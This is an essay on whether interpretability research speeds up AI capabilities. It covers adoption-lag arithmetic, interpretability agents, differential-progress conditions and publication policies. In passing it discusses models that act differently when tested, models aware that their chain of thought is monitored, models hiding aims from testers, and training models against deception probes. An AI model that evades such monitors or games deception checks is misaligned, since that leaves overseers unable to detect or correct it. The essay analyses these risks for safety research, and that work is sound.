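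Olah saw two ways to bring more researchers into interpretability. Existing machine-learning researchers might switch, since the field still offered easy discoveries and didn't require the largest computers. The field could also recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study circuits and pathways. Switching could hurt the machine-learning researchers' careers, because hiring and promotion depended on papers that set new records. Olah founded an academic journal, Distill, to give people credit for explanations.

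In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes distinguished two kinds of understanding. He thought that knowing how a particular trained model works is great for safety, while knowing why an architecture or training method is effective does a lot for capabilities and little for safety. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind to lead to the second. Researchers typically learn only whether an experiment raised or lowered the loss, which is one or two bits of information. They could learn far more from the same experiment if they understood the resulting model. For example, in the image network InceptionV1, the neurons that detect curvature in three dimensions all form in one place, so adding neurons there might make the network better at judging shapes.

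Olah then gave a reason to doubt his own example. While his team was working out that extra neurons might help, someone else had added new layers, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. The best case he knew of in which this approach had improved capabilities was a paper on checkerboard artifacts, grid patterns that appear in images made by some networks. He noted that even this success helped get models to do what people intended more than it raised a benchmark score.

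Olah had asked machine-learning researchers he respected at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them wanted steps they could take to improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could offer such steps, but that it would then also help capabilities. If he was right, the field can't easily grow that way without spillover. In a slow takeoff, the extra researchers might have years to offset the spillover with safety work.

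Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended the bet against Raemon's worry that a partial understanding might be worse than none. He thought the direct effect of understanding AI better is that people build systems that are useful and do what they want. Raemon's worry also assumes that people will pass through a dangerous stage of partial understanding, and Shah gives less weight to arguments that need more such assumptions. He also pointed out that the worry has an awkward consequence, because if that stage exists and understanding improves gradually, people will reach it and die there. The best plan would then be to skip the stage or to work in secret until they can build systems that are both powerful and safe.

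Shah added that his outlook would not be very accurate if takeoff were discontinuous. Their different views on takeoff may explain much of the disagreement, since Raemon had become more open to the idea of a continuous takeoff but still had no strong view.

By 2026, neither the change in the field nor the acceleration had clearly happened. McGrath's intentional design is close to what Olah hoped for, but it was also mostly a plan.

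### A toy model of adoption

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the length of the rise matters. Suppose a useful tool appears just as the rise begins. Let T now stand for the number of years the rise would take without the tool (a length of time, where it was a date before). Let L be the adoption lag, the number of years until capabilities teams are using it. From then on, the tool speeds up their work by a fraction s. The work that remains would have taken T − L years and now takes (T − L)/(1 + s), so the world loses

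(T − L) · s/(1 + s)

years of preparation time if T is greater than L, and nothing otherwise.

With T = 10, L = 2.5 and s = 0.05, the loss is 7.5 × 0.05/1.05 ≈ 0.36 years, or 4.3 months. With T = 1 and the same lag, the rise ends before anyone uses the tool, so the loss is zero. I invented the value of s, because nobody has measured how much interpretability speeds up capabilities work. The table uses s = 5% throughout and gives the loss in months.

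| Length of the rise | Lag of 2.5 years | Lag of 9 months | Lag of 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 3 years | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A slow takeoff loses more months, as the fourth premise implies, but it also has more months in total. Losing 4.3 months out of ten years and losing 0.4 months out of one year are both losses of 3.6%. For a given s, the share lost depends only on the ratio of L to T and cannot exceed s/(1 + s), which is 4.8% here. In the ten-year case, safety researchers would also have just over seven years to use the tool, which is a lot of testing time compared with the 4.3 months lost.

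The least realistic assumption is that the tool appears when the rise begins. If researchers published it five years earlier, capabilities teams may already be using it by then, making the adoption lag L effectively zero. In that case, the loss in a one-year takeoff is about 17 days. So someone who expects a fast takeoff in the 2030s can't count on the adoption lag to prevent spillover from work published today.

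The model also applies to the deep insight. If a discovery doubles the speed of capabilities work (s = 1) and developers need only a month to apply it (L = 1 month), a one-year takeoff shrinks by 5.5 months. As a share of the takeoff, this is far larger than any figure in the table. Almost all of the danger in a fast takeoff therefore comes from rare discoveries with a very large s and a very short L, and averages over ordinary papers are poor evidence about those discoveries.

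### How long adoption has taken

Two cases give a rough idea of L. The H3 paper came out nine months after the induction-heads paper it drew on. Sparse autoencoders took longer. Early papers applied them to language models in September 2023, and the Qwen Team's report on using them in development came about 32 months later.

The difference makes sense because Fu's group needed an idea and two small tests on tiny models, while the Qwen Team needed trained autoencoders for several large models, labels for the features, and a way to turn a feature into a training signal. A design insight can probably reach a capabilities team much faster than a set of tools can.

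Both figures understate the time to full adoption, because H3 was a research model and *Qwen-Scope* was a demonstration. Released models with layers related to H3's successors, such as Qwen3-Next, appeared about three and a half years after the induction-heads paper, and by then the paper's influence was faint. Both figures also come from research that somebody used. Most interpretability papers have no measurable lag because no capabilities team has used them, and leaving them out makes adoption look faster than it typically is.

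By Davidson's estimates, the chance that the rise lasts longer than a 32-month adoption lag is a little over 50% when he counts tasks in the whole economy, and a little over 70% when he counts tasks in AI research. For a nine-month lag, both figures are above 75%.

### AI agents that do the interpretability

Much of the lag comes from research labour. To explain a circuit, people study what each component attends to, guess what it does, change its activity to test the guess, and start again if they are wrong. AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use tools over many steps, have begun to do some of this work.

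In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers that had learned to imitate short programs, so their circuits were already known to the researchers. One transformer reads a string of tokens and computes what fraction so far have been the letter "x". A component in its first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The agent received the circuit with some example inputs and outputs, and had to choose one of five role labels for each component, describe what the component does, and say what task the whole circuit performs.

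The agent worked through one component at a time. It wrote code to observe the component and proposed a hypothesis, then intervened on the component to test it. If the test refuted the hypothesis, it tried another. Khan and colleagues ran the system with four different language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
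| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are labeled "mapper" and an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model averaged only a little better than "partially correct". Khan and colleagues graded strictly, though. They had two language models grade each description and kept the lower grade.

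The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. They failed more often when testing those hypotheses, by planning the test incompletely, writing code that crashed, or leaving the hypothesis unresolved. This matters for adoption because an engineer who acts on a wrong diagnosis wastes a training run. The circuits were also tiny, with two components on average. Claude correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a larger circuit that helps Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, add three numbers.

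Other researchers had already published an analysis of the Llama circuit, so Claude may have remembered some of the answer. To study this problem, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the circuits from six published analyses, including one circuit with 64 attention heads, and compared its explanations with those of the human experts. The agent looked competitive, but Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. The agent also did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass, so there was little sign that designing its own experiments had helped.

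The human explanations had faults too. Experts had described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that disagrees with a published paper may therefore be right, which makes the agent's reliability harder to judge.

Other systems automate more of the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that explains known features and looks for new ones. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a group of agents that take a topic from a person, form hypotheses, run experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, check the evidence, and revise their ideas.

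Suppose the lag L is 32 months, and half of that time goes to work that such agents can do ten times as fast. The other half goes to work they can't speed up, such as fitting tools into a company's systems and persuading people to trust them. L would then fall to 16 + 1.6 = 17.6 months. Adoption could happen within a two-year takeoff, but with s at 5%, the time lost would be only about nine days.

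The agents might also make interpretability less attractive compared with black-box repair. An agent that can trace a circuit can probably also write a thousand new training examples, retrain a small model, and test the result overnight, which would make black-box repair easier too. Olah's main question in 2019 was whether deliberate design could beat automated trial and error, and better agents help both. If they speed up all of AI research equally, T and L shrink together and the share of the rise that spillover takes away doesn't change.

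### How to read measures of progress

Christiano's test can't be applied until world output has doubled in four years or in one, so predicting whether takeoff will be slow or fast requires other measures. A common one is the task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But even a horizon that doubles at a steady rate is consistent with both kinds of takeoff. Each doubling may let AI do a bit more of the economy's work, so that the effects build up over years. Or the ability to do tasks of a few days may add little until models can complete whole research projects, and then four more doublings would take them from one-week projects to sixteen-week ones.

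Developers can also estimate what share of their own research AI does. The effect on their pace is smaller than one might expect. If AI does a share p of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest as fast as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − p)

The speedup is a factor of about 1.3 when AI does a quarter of the work, 2 when it does half, 4 when it does three quarters, and 10 when it does nine tenths. So if AI's share rises steadily, the pace of progress rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. This calculation leaves out work that AI might do and nobody would otherwise have done, such as extra experiments, but people still limit the pace as long as they have to do some part of every project.

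A developer that finds no sustained doubling of its research pace can conclude that AI hasn't effectively taken over half of its research. A doubling could still be near, though, because an increase in AI's share of the research from 40% to 60% raises the limit on the speedup from about 1.7 times to 2.5 times.

The experiments with interpretability agents are also consistent with either a slow or a fast takeoff. Someone who expects a slow takeoff will see weaker research assistants arriving first and already doing useful parts of the job, as predicted. But the stronger models' hypotheses were usually sound, and much of the trouble came when they tested them. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can therefore argue that agents might add little to the pace of research until they can check their own work, and then take over the whole research process at once.

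## What follows for choosing, publishing and funding research

A researcher who expects some spillover still has to decide whether a project is worth doing and who should see the results. Most writers on this question start from differential progress, the idea that research should advance safety by a larger proportion than capabilities. The idea is older than language models, and Nick Bostrom's early example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had weapons. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommend the principle to governments and philanthropists who fund research. They cite low-emission technologies, which people have deliberately pushed ahead of the alternatives.

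### A condition for differential progress

Suppose that capabilities researchers would reach some dangerous level of capability in T years, and that safety researchers do r units of useful work a year until then. The total is rT. Now someone publishes a result that speeds up safety work by a fraction a and capabilities work by a fraction c. Safety researchers do r(1 + a) units a year but have only T/(1 + c) years, so the total becomes

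rT × (1 + a)/(1 + c)

Interpretability research increases the total safety work done before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability only if it speeds up safety research by a larger percentage than it speeds up capabilities research. If it speeds up safety research by 10% and capabilities research by 2%, safety researchers get about 8% more done, even though the dangerous level arrives about 2% sooner. If the two figures are swapped, they get about 7% less done.

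Both a and c are shares, and safety and capabilities research differ greatly in size. Suppose there are 200 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, and a finding is worth ten extra people to each field. Then a is 5% and c is 0.05%. To break even, the finding would have to be worth 1,000 extra people to capabilities research. A LessWrong commenter argued along these lines in 2023, saying that so few people work on interpretability that publishing is very good for relative progress, unless someone has a strong argument that interpretability in particular helps capabilities.

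The small-field argument works for a finding that settles one question, but a tool becomes more valuable as more people use it. If a debugging package makes its users 3% faster, and the same share of people in both fields use it, it speeds up both fields by the same proportion, so a and c are equal regardless of the fields' sizes. The argument is therefore much better for a paper about one model's deceptive behaviour than for software that any engineer can install.

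Nobody knows how to measure a or c before a project starts. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *A note about differential technological development* warns that such estimates can support any conclusion, and that people will want to conclude that their own work is good on balance. A funder could reduce this problem a little by asking someone with no stake in the project to write down an estimate of c in advance.

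### What the condition takes for granted

Soares doesn't accept that research is good if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He often hears people justify their research this way, and he thinks most such research does more harm than good because some safety work has to happen in sequence.

In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 parallel person-years.

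In general, if the longest sequence takes S years and a result does nothing to shorten it, researchers finish in time only if

T/(1 + c) ≥ S

With T = 26 and S = 25, c can be at most 4%, and the value of a doesn't matter. With T = 40, c could be as high as 60%. With T = 20, researchers won't finish the sequence even if they avoid spillover. A small loss of time changes whether they finish only when T is slightly longer than S. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, there is a 1% chance that T falls in the half-year where a c of 2% would stop them from finishing. That is a serious risk if the outcome is catastrophe, but it is one to weigh against the benefits, and Soares's example makes the harm look more certain than it is.

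Interpretability fares badly on his account. His clearest example of work that people can do side by side is many researchers using good transparency tools to study an artificial mind, while his clearest example of sequential work is finding the right concepts for a theory of minds, which he compares to Einstein's work on general relativity. A commenter objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up a great deal when more people join, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle.

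Another commenter asked whether building AGI also has a sequential part. If it does, a result that only speeds up parallel work might not make AGI arrive any sooner. This seems a fair point about many of the efficiency gains from interpretability, since a team that saves a week of debugging may spend the next week waiting for a larger computer.

The condition also treats danger as beginning at one fixed level of capability. A reply to *A note about differential technological development* instead considers the time between people seeing roughly how AGI will work and the first strong superintelligence. The writer guesses that each doubling of this time is worth something like 0.5% to 1% of the future. Keeping the systems in use close to what is technically possible might help, presumably because it leaves fewer unused ideas for someone to exploit all at once. On this view, an early, gradual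 capability gain could even be good.

The capability level at which systems become dangerous might also rise if a result leads developers to build systems that people understand better. Some people also expect the risk to peak when AI is somewhat more capable than humans. AI would be doing much of the research by then, and it may learn to automate capabilities work before safety work because progress in capabilities is easier to score. A method that AI could use for safety research would then be worth more than its effect on today's researchers suggests.

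Finally, the formula assumes that progress adds up, so that 10% more work brings a solution 10% closer. Soares has noticed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". A talented newcomer usually starts a new line of research instead of helping to finish an existing one, so four times as many people don't finish in a quarter of the time. Interpretability researchers probably stack better than most, since they share software and build on each other's results. But a test that catches three quarters of deceptive models may be much less than three quarters as useful as one that catches them all.

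### If real understanding helps both sides

In April 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, with short statements from several colleagues. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said the H3 architecture was one of the things that prompted Hobbhahn and Chan's article, but thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind in either direction. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of only two cases in which work on real networks had led to capability gains. They did not find this very reassuring, because they thought interpretability's usefulness for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Having so few cases might only mean that the tools weren't yet good enough for either.

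Lucius, a contributor who gave only his first name, made the stronger version of the argument:

1. To align a model and rule out deception, researchers need to understand it almost completely. He suggested they should be able to write a language model by hand in the programming language C, without any training, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.
2. Developers found current architectures largely by guesswork, so these designs are probably far from the best that the hardware and data allow.
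3. People who understood language models that well could therefore build much stronger ones.
4. Interpretability in 2023 was nowhere near this level, so its harmless record says little about what would happen if it succeeded.

The fourth step follows from the others. Suppose that a = αu and c = γu, where u is how well researchers understand neural networks and α (alpha) and γ (gamma) are constants. When u is close to zero, so are a and c. A history of little spillover is then evidence that u is small, but it isn't evidence about the ratio of α to γ.

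However, that ratio determines whether the research is worth doing. If α is larger than γ, a is larger than c at every level of understanding and the research gets better as it succeeds, but if γ is larger, it gets worse. Proportionality raises the stakes without establishing which coefficient is larger. Neel Nanda took roughly the first view. He expected the benefits for safety and capabilities to be correlated, but thought interpretability was far better on balance than most capabilities work. He also thought researchers should plan for success, because if the field stayed as bad at interpretability as it was then, they should do something else.

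Strict proportionality also has exceptions. Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand make them perform worse. Examples include dividing a network into modules and forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck. For these methods c is zero or negative, and Casper thought it might be especially important to publish them.

The first step of Lucius's argument has weakened since 2023. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summarises Nanda's view as having moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The steering vector that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour under test required only a patchy understanding of the model, and it's hard to see how anyone could use it to design a better architecture. So some safety uses need much less understanding than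 Lucius expected, though his argument still applies to any plan that depends on near-complete understanding.

### Two replies: better designs and wider use

One reply to the worry is that capability gains based on understanding may be safer than the gains they replace. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the overlap of many concepts in the same neurons. It might cut the computation that transformers need to a tenth and make them easier to interpret. That could be better than developers getting the same capabilities through scale and trial and error.

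Hobbhahn and Chan also see the weakness of this reply, which is that other people would soon modify the new design by trial and error, and some of the changes would make it hard to interpret again. A commenter added that someone could build an AGI out of well-understood parts without anyone understanding the whole. H3 is a small example, because its designers copied an idea from an understood circuit, but a trained H3 model is still a long list of learned numbers.

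Spillover from interpretability may also increase as models grow. In a comment on Soares's 2023 post *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, one reader said they had been fairly sure that architectural progress came from tinkering. Others had persuaded them that tinkering becomes expensive when each model costs more to train, and that researchers may then look to interpretability for ideas. More of AI progress would then come from understanding models.

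A commenter called 1a3orn gave the other reply, arguing that solving interpretability also takes good tools, and that tools improve through use. People who want secrecy, in this view, tend to imagine that one brilliant insight will be enough. Cars, guns and PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) all got better through thousands of small changes by many people. The commenter would prefer a world where, after five years, capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can and does look inside their models.

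If developers in this world reach in 4.5 years what would have taken them 5, then 1 + c is 5/4.5, and c is about 11%. To meet the condition, the tools would have to speed up safety work by more than 11%. That seems achievable for tools that everyone uses every day, but most users would be improving products, and only some of what they learned would help with safety.

### Funding what companies won't build

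Funders can also ask what would happen without their money. If companies will build debugging tools for profit, a safety funder who pays for them mostly gets them built sooner. Suppose a company would release such a tool in a year, and a grant would produce one in nine months. The grant would add three months of use, while the same money spent on a deception test that nobody else would build for four years could add four years of use. Even if the debugging tool is twice as useful per month, funding the deception test would add eight times as much value.

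The harm from a grant, like the benefit, includes only what would not have happened without it. A grant that brings a debugging tool forward by three months causes at most three months of the tool's spillover. If others would soon build the tool anyway, that is more a reason to spend the money elsewhere than a warning against funding debugging tools.

If those tools are left to companies, they may arrive too late, or a company may keep them to itself, as Goodfire has done with one of its training methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team says it particularly values work that produces results within two to five years, because it considers scenarios where AGI arrives that soon the most important to influence. A funder who shares this view can't wait four years for a commercial tool, and might reasonably pay for a version that outside safety researchers can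 use now.

Commercial tools may also address the wrong problems, because companies investigate faults that customers or testers notice. In Goodfire's example of ChatGPT's flattery, testers complained first. A model that successfully hid its aims would prompt no such complaint, so no customer would order a tool to detect those aims.

Companies build more than debugging tools. In June 2026, Goodfire published a method for predicting what a model will learn from its training data, which is the kind of product one would expect from a company. A week earlier, it had published a way to monitor whether a model is aware of being tested, which is much closer to detecting deception. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also do such work.

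A developer can't provide an independent check on its own models. When a company designs a safety test, runs it and decides whether to release the model, outsiders largely have to take its word. Non-experts struggle to judge a claim that researchers have understood a model's circuits, and even well-meaning researchers can overestimate how well they understand a model. The case for funding independent checks therefore seems stronger than the case for funding research on deception wherever it happens. A suitable grant would pay for repeating a company's published analysis with different tools, which few companies would fund themselves.

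### Rockets and interpretability

A suspicion about companies' incentives underlies much of this debate. In October 2024, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* noted that the space race took 4.4% of the United States federal budget at its peak. This had surprised the writer until a friend remarked that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The writer had also wondered why interpretability was becoming such a large part of alignment research, and the friend similarly explained that a partial view inside a network lets companies see where it is inefficient and improve it.

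Researchers might believe they are saving the world while companies support their work for another reason. The post advises them to ask "Who will cite my work?" instead of whether they can think of a good use for it. It also advises them to start from how the world could be saved and work backwards to a project, because a job title with "safety" in it is a poor guide.

Several people disputed the history. Less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which have little to do with missiles. NASA usually adapted its rockets from military designs, so much of the technology flowed from the military to NASA. One reader thought the government mostly wanted to impress neutral countries. Others defended part of the analogy, since satellites turned out to have many military uses and nobody could be sure at the time which parts of the programme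 would prove useful to the military.

Commenters gave less sinister reasons for interpretability's popularity. They said that projects are easy to define, results come quickly, and an academic can explain the subject without sounding strange. One described some of the alternatives as "utterly soul grinding" to work on. Another suggested that students choose interpretability because it also qualifies them for well-paid engineering jobs, and that companies like to hire people with those skills. A third agreed that commercial incentives shape a lot of safety work, but was quite sceptical that interpretability gets much more money because it is directly useful for products. They guessed that less than half of AI companies' work on preventing an AI takeover is funded for its direct commercial value.

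The writer accepted that accessibility was a large part of the explanation, perhaps the main one, but still thought interpretability had strong potential to boost capabilities. The analogy gives a reason to expect companies to support the work, but no way to estimate how much they gain. The advice about citations also needs a small change. Researchers often cite work that had little practical effect on theirs, so it would be more useful to ask who will work differently because of the result.

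### Five policies for publication

Richard, who also gave only his first name in the 2023 post, thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research was straightforwardly good. He ranked spillover low among the things to worry about. He suspected that the objections came more from moral rules against ever advancing capabilities than from an estimate of the consequences.

Nanda thought people paid too much attention to publication. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have chosen another project. He cared more about the field's culture, and didn't want people to gain status by making models better. He would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher in a way that doesn't depend on understanding the model. He considered indirect effects too hard to track, and "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for a field that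 needs to grow. He also thought newcomers worry far too much, since an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough.

Casper concluded that work too risky to publish is often too risky to do, because someone may misuse or copy it even if it is unpublished. He wanted any such work to be done by people who would not profit from it.

Soares disagrees, because he thinks some of the risky work is necessary. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he proposes a network of people in different organisations who share their findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He didn't think the field was close to dangerous insights in 2023, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements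 before it had made AI safe, so researchers would need to start working privately before then. He also thought it was much more important to stop people publishing work that aims directly at capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan would decide case by case how widely to share a result. Their options are a private document for a few trusted people, a post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, a public preprint, and a conference paper. Each reaches more people than the one before, but a smaller share of them care about safety. Foundational insights should go to the small group first, because such insights can change how people design or train models. Hobbhahn and Chan considered detection methods such as probes less risky, and considered reports of another circuit to carry very little risk.

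They gave two reasons to be careful even when the expected harm is small: nobody can unpublish a result, and a few results cause most of the good and most of the damage. If 1 finding in 100 were seriously harmful, a researcher who published five at random would have a 95% chance of seeing no serious harm (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). Five good experiences are therefore very weak evidence about whether to publish a sixth finding that looks much more important.

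The circle of trusted readers is the weak point of both Soares's policy and Hobbhahn and Chan's. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking a finding, a group of ten has a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% chance of keeping it secret for a year, but a group of 50 has only about a 61% chance. Smaller groups are safer but learn less. Many of the best interpretability researchers also work for companies that build frontier models, and they may find it hard to keep a personal promise when their employer wants the result.

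Nobody in the discussion offered a tested way to run such a network. Lucius wanted confidentiality agreements and vetting, set up early because there might not be time later. James Payor, who would keep most findings within one research group, proposed invitation-only workshops as a safer way to recruit people. Nanda thought this gave up too much, since Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits might draw many capable people into useful work. Payor answered that the same papers had also inspired the Hyena architecture. Others worried that outsiders would assume the worst about a field that suddenly went quiet, and that students wouldn't join a community they couldn't see.

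The disagreement depends mostly on how likely a very harmful finding is. If almost no findings are very harmful, secrecy steadily hinders research without any benefit, and Richard is right. If a few are and people can recognise them in advance, circulating those few privately does little harm. If a few are but nobody can recognise them until years later, as Lucius feared, only a general policy of secrecy would catch them, and it would also slow all the harmless work. The evidence so far fits the first case best, though it comes from a period when the tools were weak. Hobbhahn and Chan's policy is a sensible compromise because it adds almost no burden when a project is clearly harmless, as most projects are.

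### What later evidence says about the 2023 predictions

Hobbhahn and Chan predicted that tools that detect concepts or find circuits would let developers improve their models faster. Alibaba's Qwen Team has since shown that features can help fix language switching and endless repetition. Nobody has measured how much time this saves, so the prediction about speed remains untested.

They also warned against "leaking the alignment test set", which would happen if developers trained models against the tools meant to detect deception. By February 2026 people were debating this risk at a real company, Goodfire, although its published experiment concerns invented facts, not deception. They warned too that future models might read about how people measure their safety. In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that models know things like "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought", meaning their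 written reasoning. This is consistent with the warning, but a model could have learned it from many kinds of text.

According to a footnote to the 2023 post, the effect of solving superposition on capabilities would depend on the solution, and a method for listing features should help capabilities less than a deep insight into how transformers work. Sparse autoencoders are a method for listing features, and they have led to some repairs but no known leap in performance. This fits the prediction so far, but the comparison is incomplete because nobody has found the deep insight.

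Nanda hoped that interpretability could help with training from human feedback, and he expected this to benefit both capabilities and alignment. Goodfire's experiment with probes as rewards gives some support to this hope. It improved truthfulness much more than general ability, at least on one small model.

His hopes for the field's culture are harder to judge. In 2023 he wanted it to value scientific understanding over making "a number go up". By December 2025 his own team was telling researchers to test their insights on measurable tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, claims that this focus on measurement will displace understanding. It argues that interpretability methods take extra work but must compete with black-box methods that don't, so the research that survives will be whatever performs best, whether or not anyone learned something from it. The concern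 is reasonable, but the DeepMind team's intended metrics cover things like whether a model behaves differently when tested. Pursuing them could make the field shallower without causing much spillover.

Soares's main prediction remains untested, because the field hasn't succeeded to the degree he had in mind. Lucius's remains untested for the same reason.

The field's main surveys now barely discuss this question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has a single line, at the end of a long list, on how to reduce the downside risks of interpretability research. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that research with both good and bad uses calls for responsible deployment, not restrictions on the research. Their chapter on risks has headings for false confidence, failures in deployment, malicious use and resources taken from other safety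 work, but none for faster capabilities progress. This puts them close to Richard's position.

### Three projects

The policies lead to the same decision more often than their differing principles suggest. The table applies them to three possible projects. None of these people discussed the projects, so the entries are inferences from their general statements.

| Policy | Autoencoder toolkit | Deception probe | Study of why an architecture fails |
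|---|---|---|---|
| Richard | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Nanda | Publish | Publish | Probably choose another project |
| Casper | Publish | Publish | Avoid it if the result would be too risky to publish |
| Soares | Publish for now | Publish for now | Keep it in the network if it would clearly advance capabilities |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Publish | Publish | Show it to a few trusted people first |

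**A general autoencoder toolkit** would let anyone train sparse autoencoders on an open model, label the features and steer with them. Its value grows with the number of users, so the small size of the safety field is no protection, and a and c could be similar. But keeping the toolkit secret would achieve little, because anyone can already download Alibaba's autoencoders. DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders also suggest a new general toolkit would add little to either safety or capabilities. A small grant to adapt existing tools for outside auditors would make more sense.

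**A probe for deception** has the best ratio of alignment benefit to capabilities gain. Knowing that a model is lying doesn't make it better at mathematics, though it might help a developer sell a more trustworthy product. Nanda calls probes a "really boring technique" that works. But it is hard to know whether a probe detects deception at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. A funder should therefore spend much of the money for probes on test cases where researchers know the truth, such as models deliberately trained to hide something.

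Developers could train models against the probe, which would make it less useful as a held-out check. For this reason, which is separate from concerns about capabilities, the researchers might still keep one set of test cases, and perhaps a second probe, private when they publish the method and its error rates.

**A study of why an architecture fails** is the hardest case. A researcher might ask why a fast new design forgets facts from the start of a long document. The answer might tell engineers exactly what to add, as the work on recall did for the successors of H3, and they could use it within months. This is a bad sign by Nanda's test, because a capabilities researcher would benefit directly without needing to understand the model any better. Other teams would probably find the answer soon, which limits both the harm and the benefit. If the result looks important, Hobbhahn and Chan's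 advice to show it to a few people first seems right.

It can be very hard to tell how far an interpretability study is from practical use. Nanda studied grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, in toy models far from the state of the art. Nanda was surprised when another researcher suggested that this work might one day speed up capabilities. The other researcher thought that someone might use the explanation to make networks generalise sooner, but agreed that the work was clearly good on balance. Unlike a study of puzzling behaviour in a toy model, a study of a known weakness in a commercial design has engineers waiting for its results, though both may use the same methods.

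The researcher could also switch to studying whether a deception probe still works on new models that mix attention with other kinds of layer, since probes and autoencoders were mostly developed on ordinary transformers. This would need much of the same skill. If the probe failed, explaining why would help the people who monitor the model and offer very little to those trying to improve its memory.
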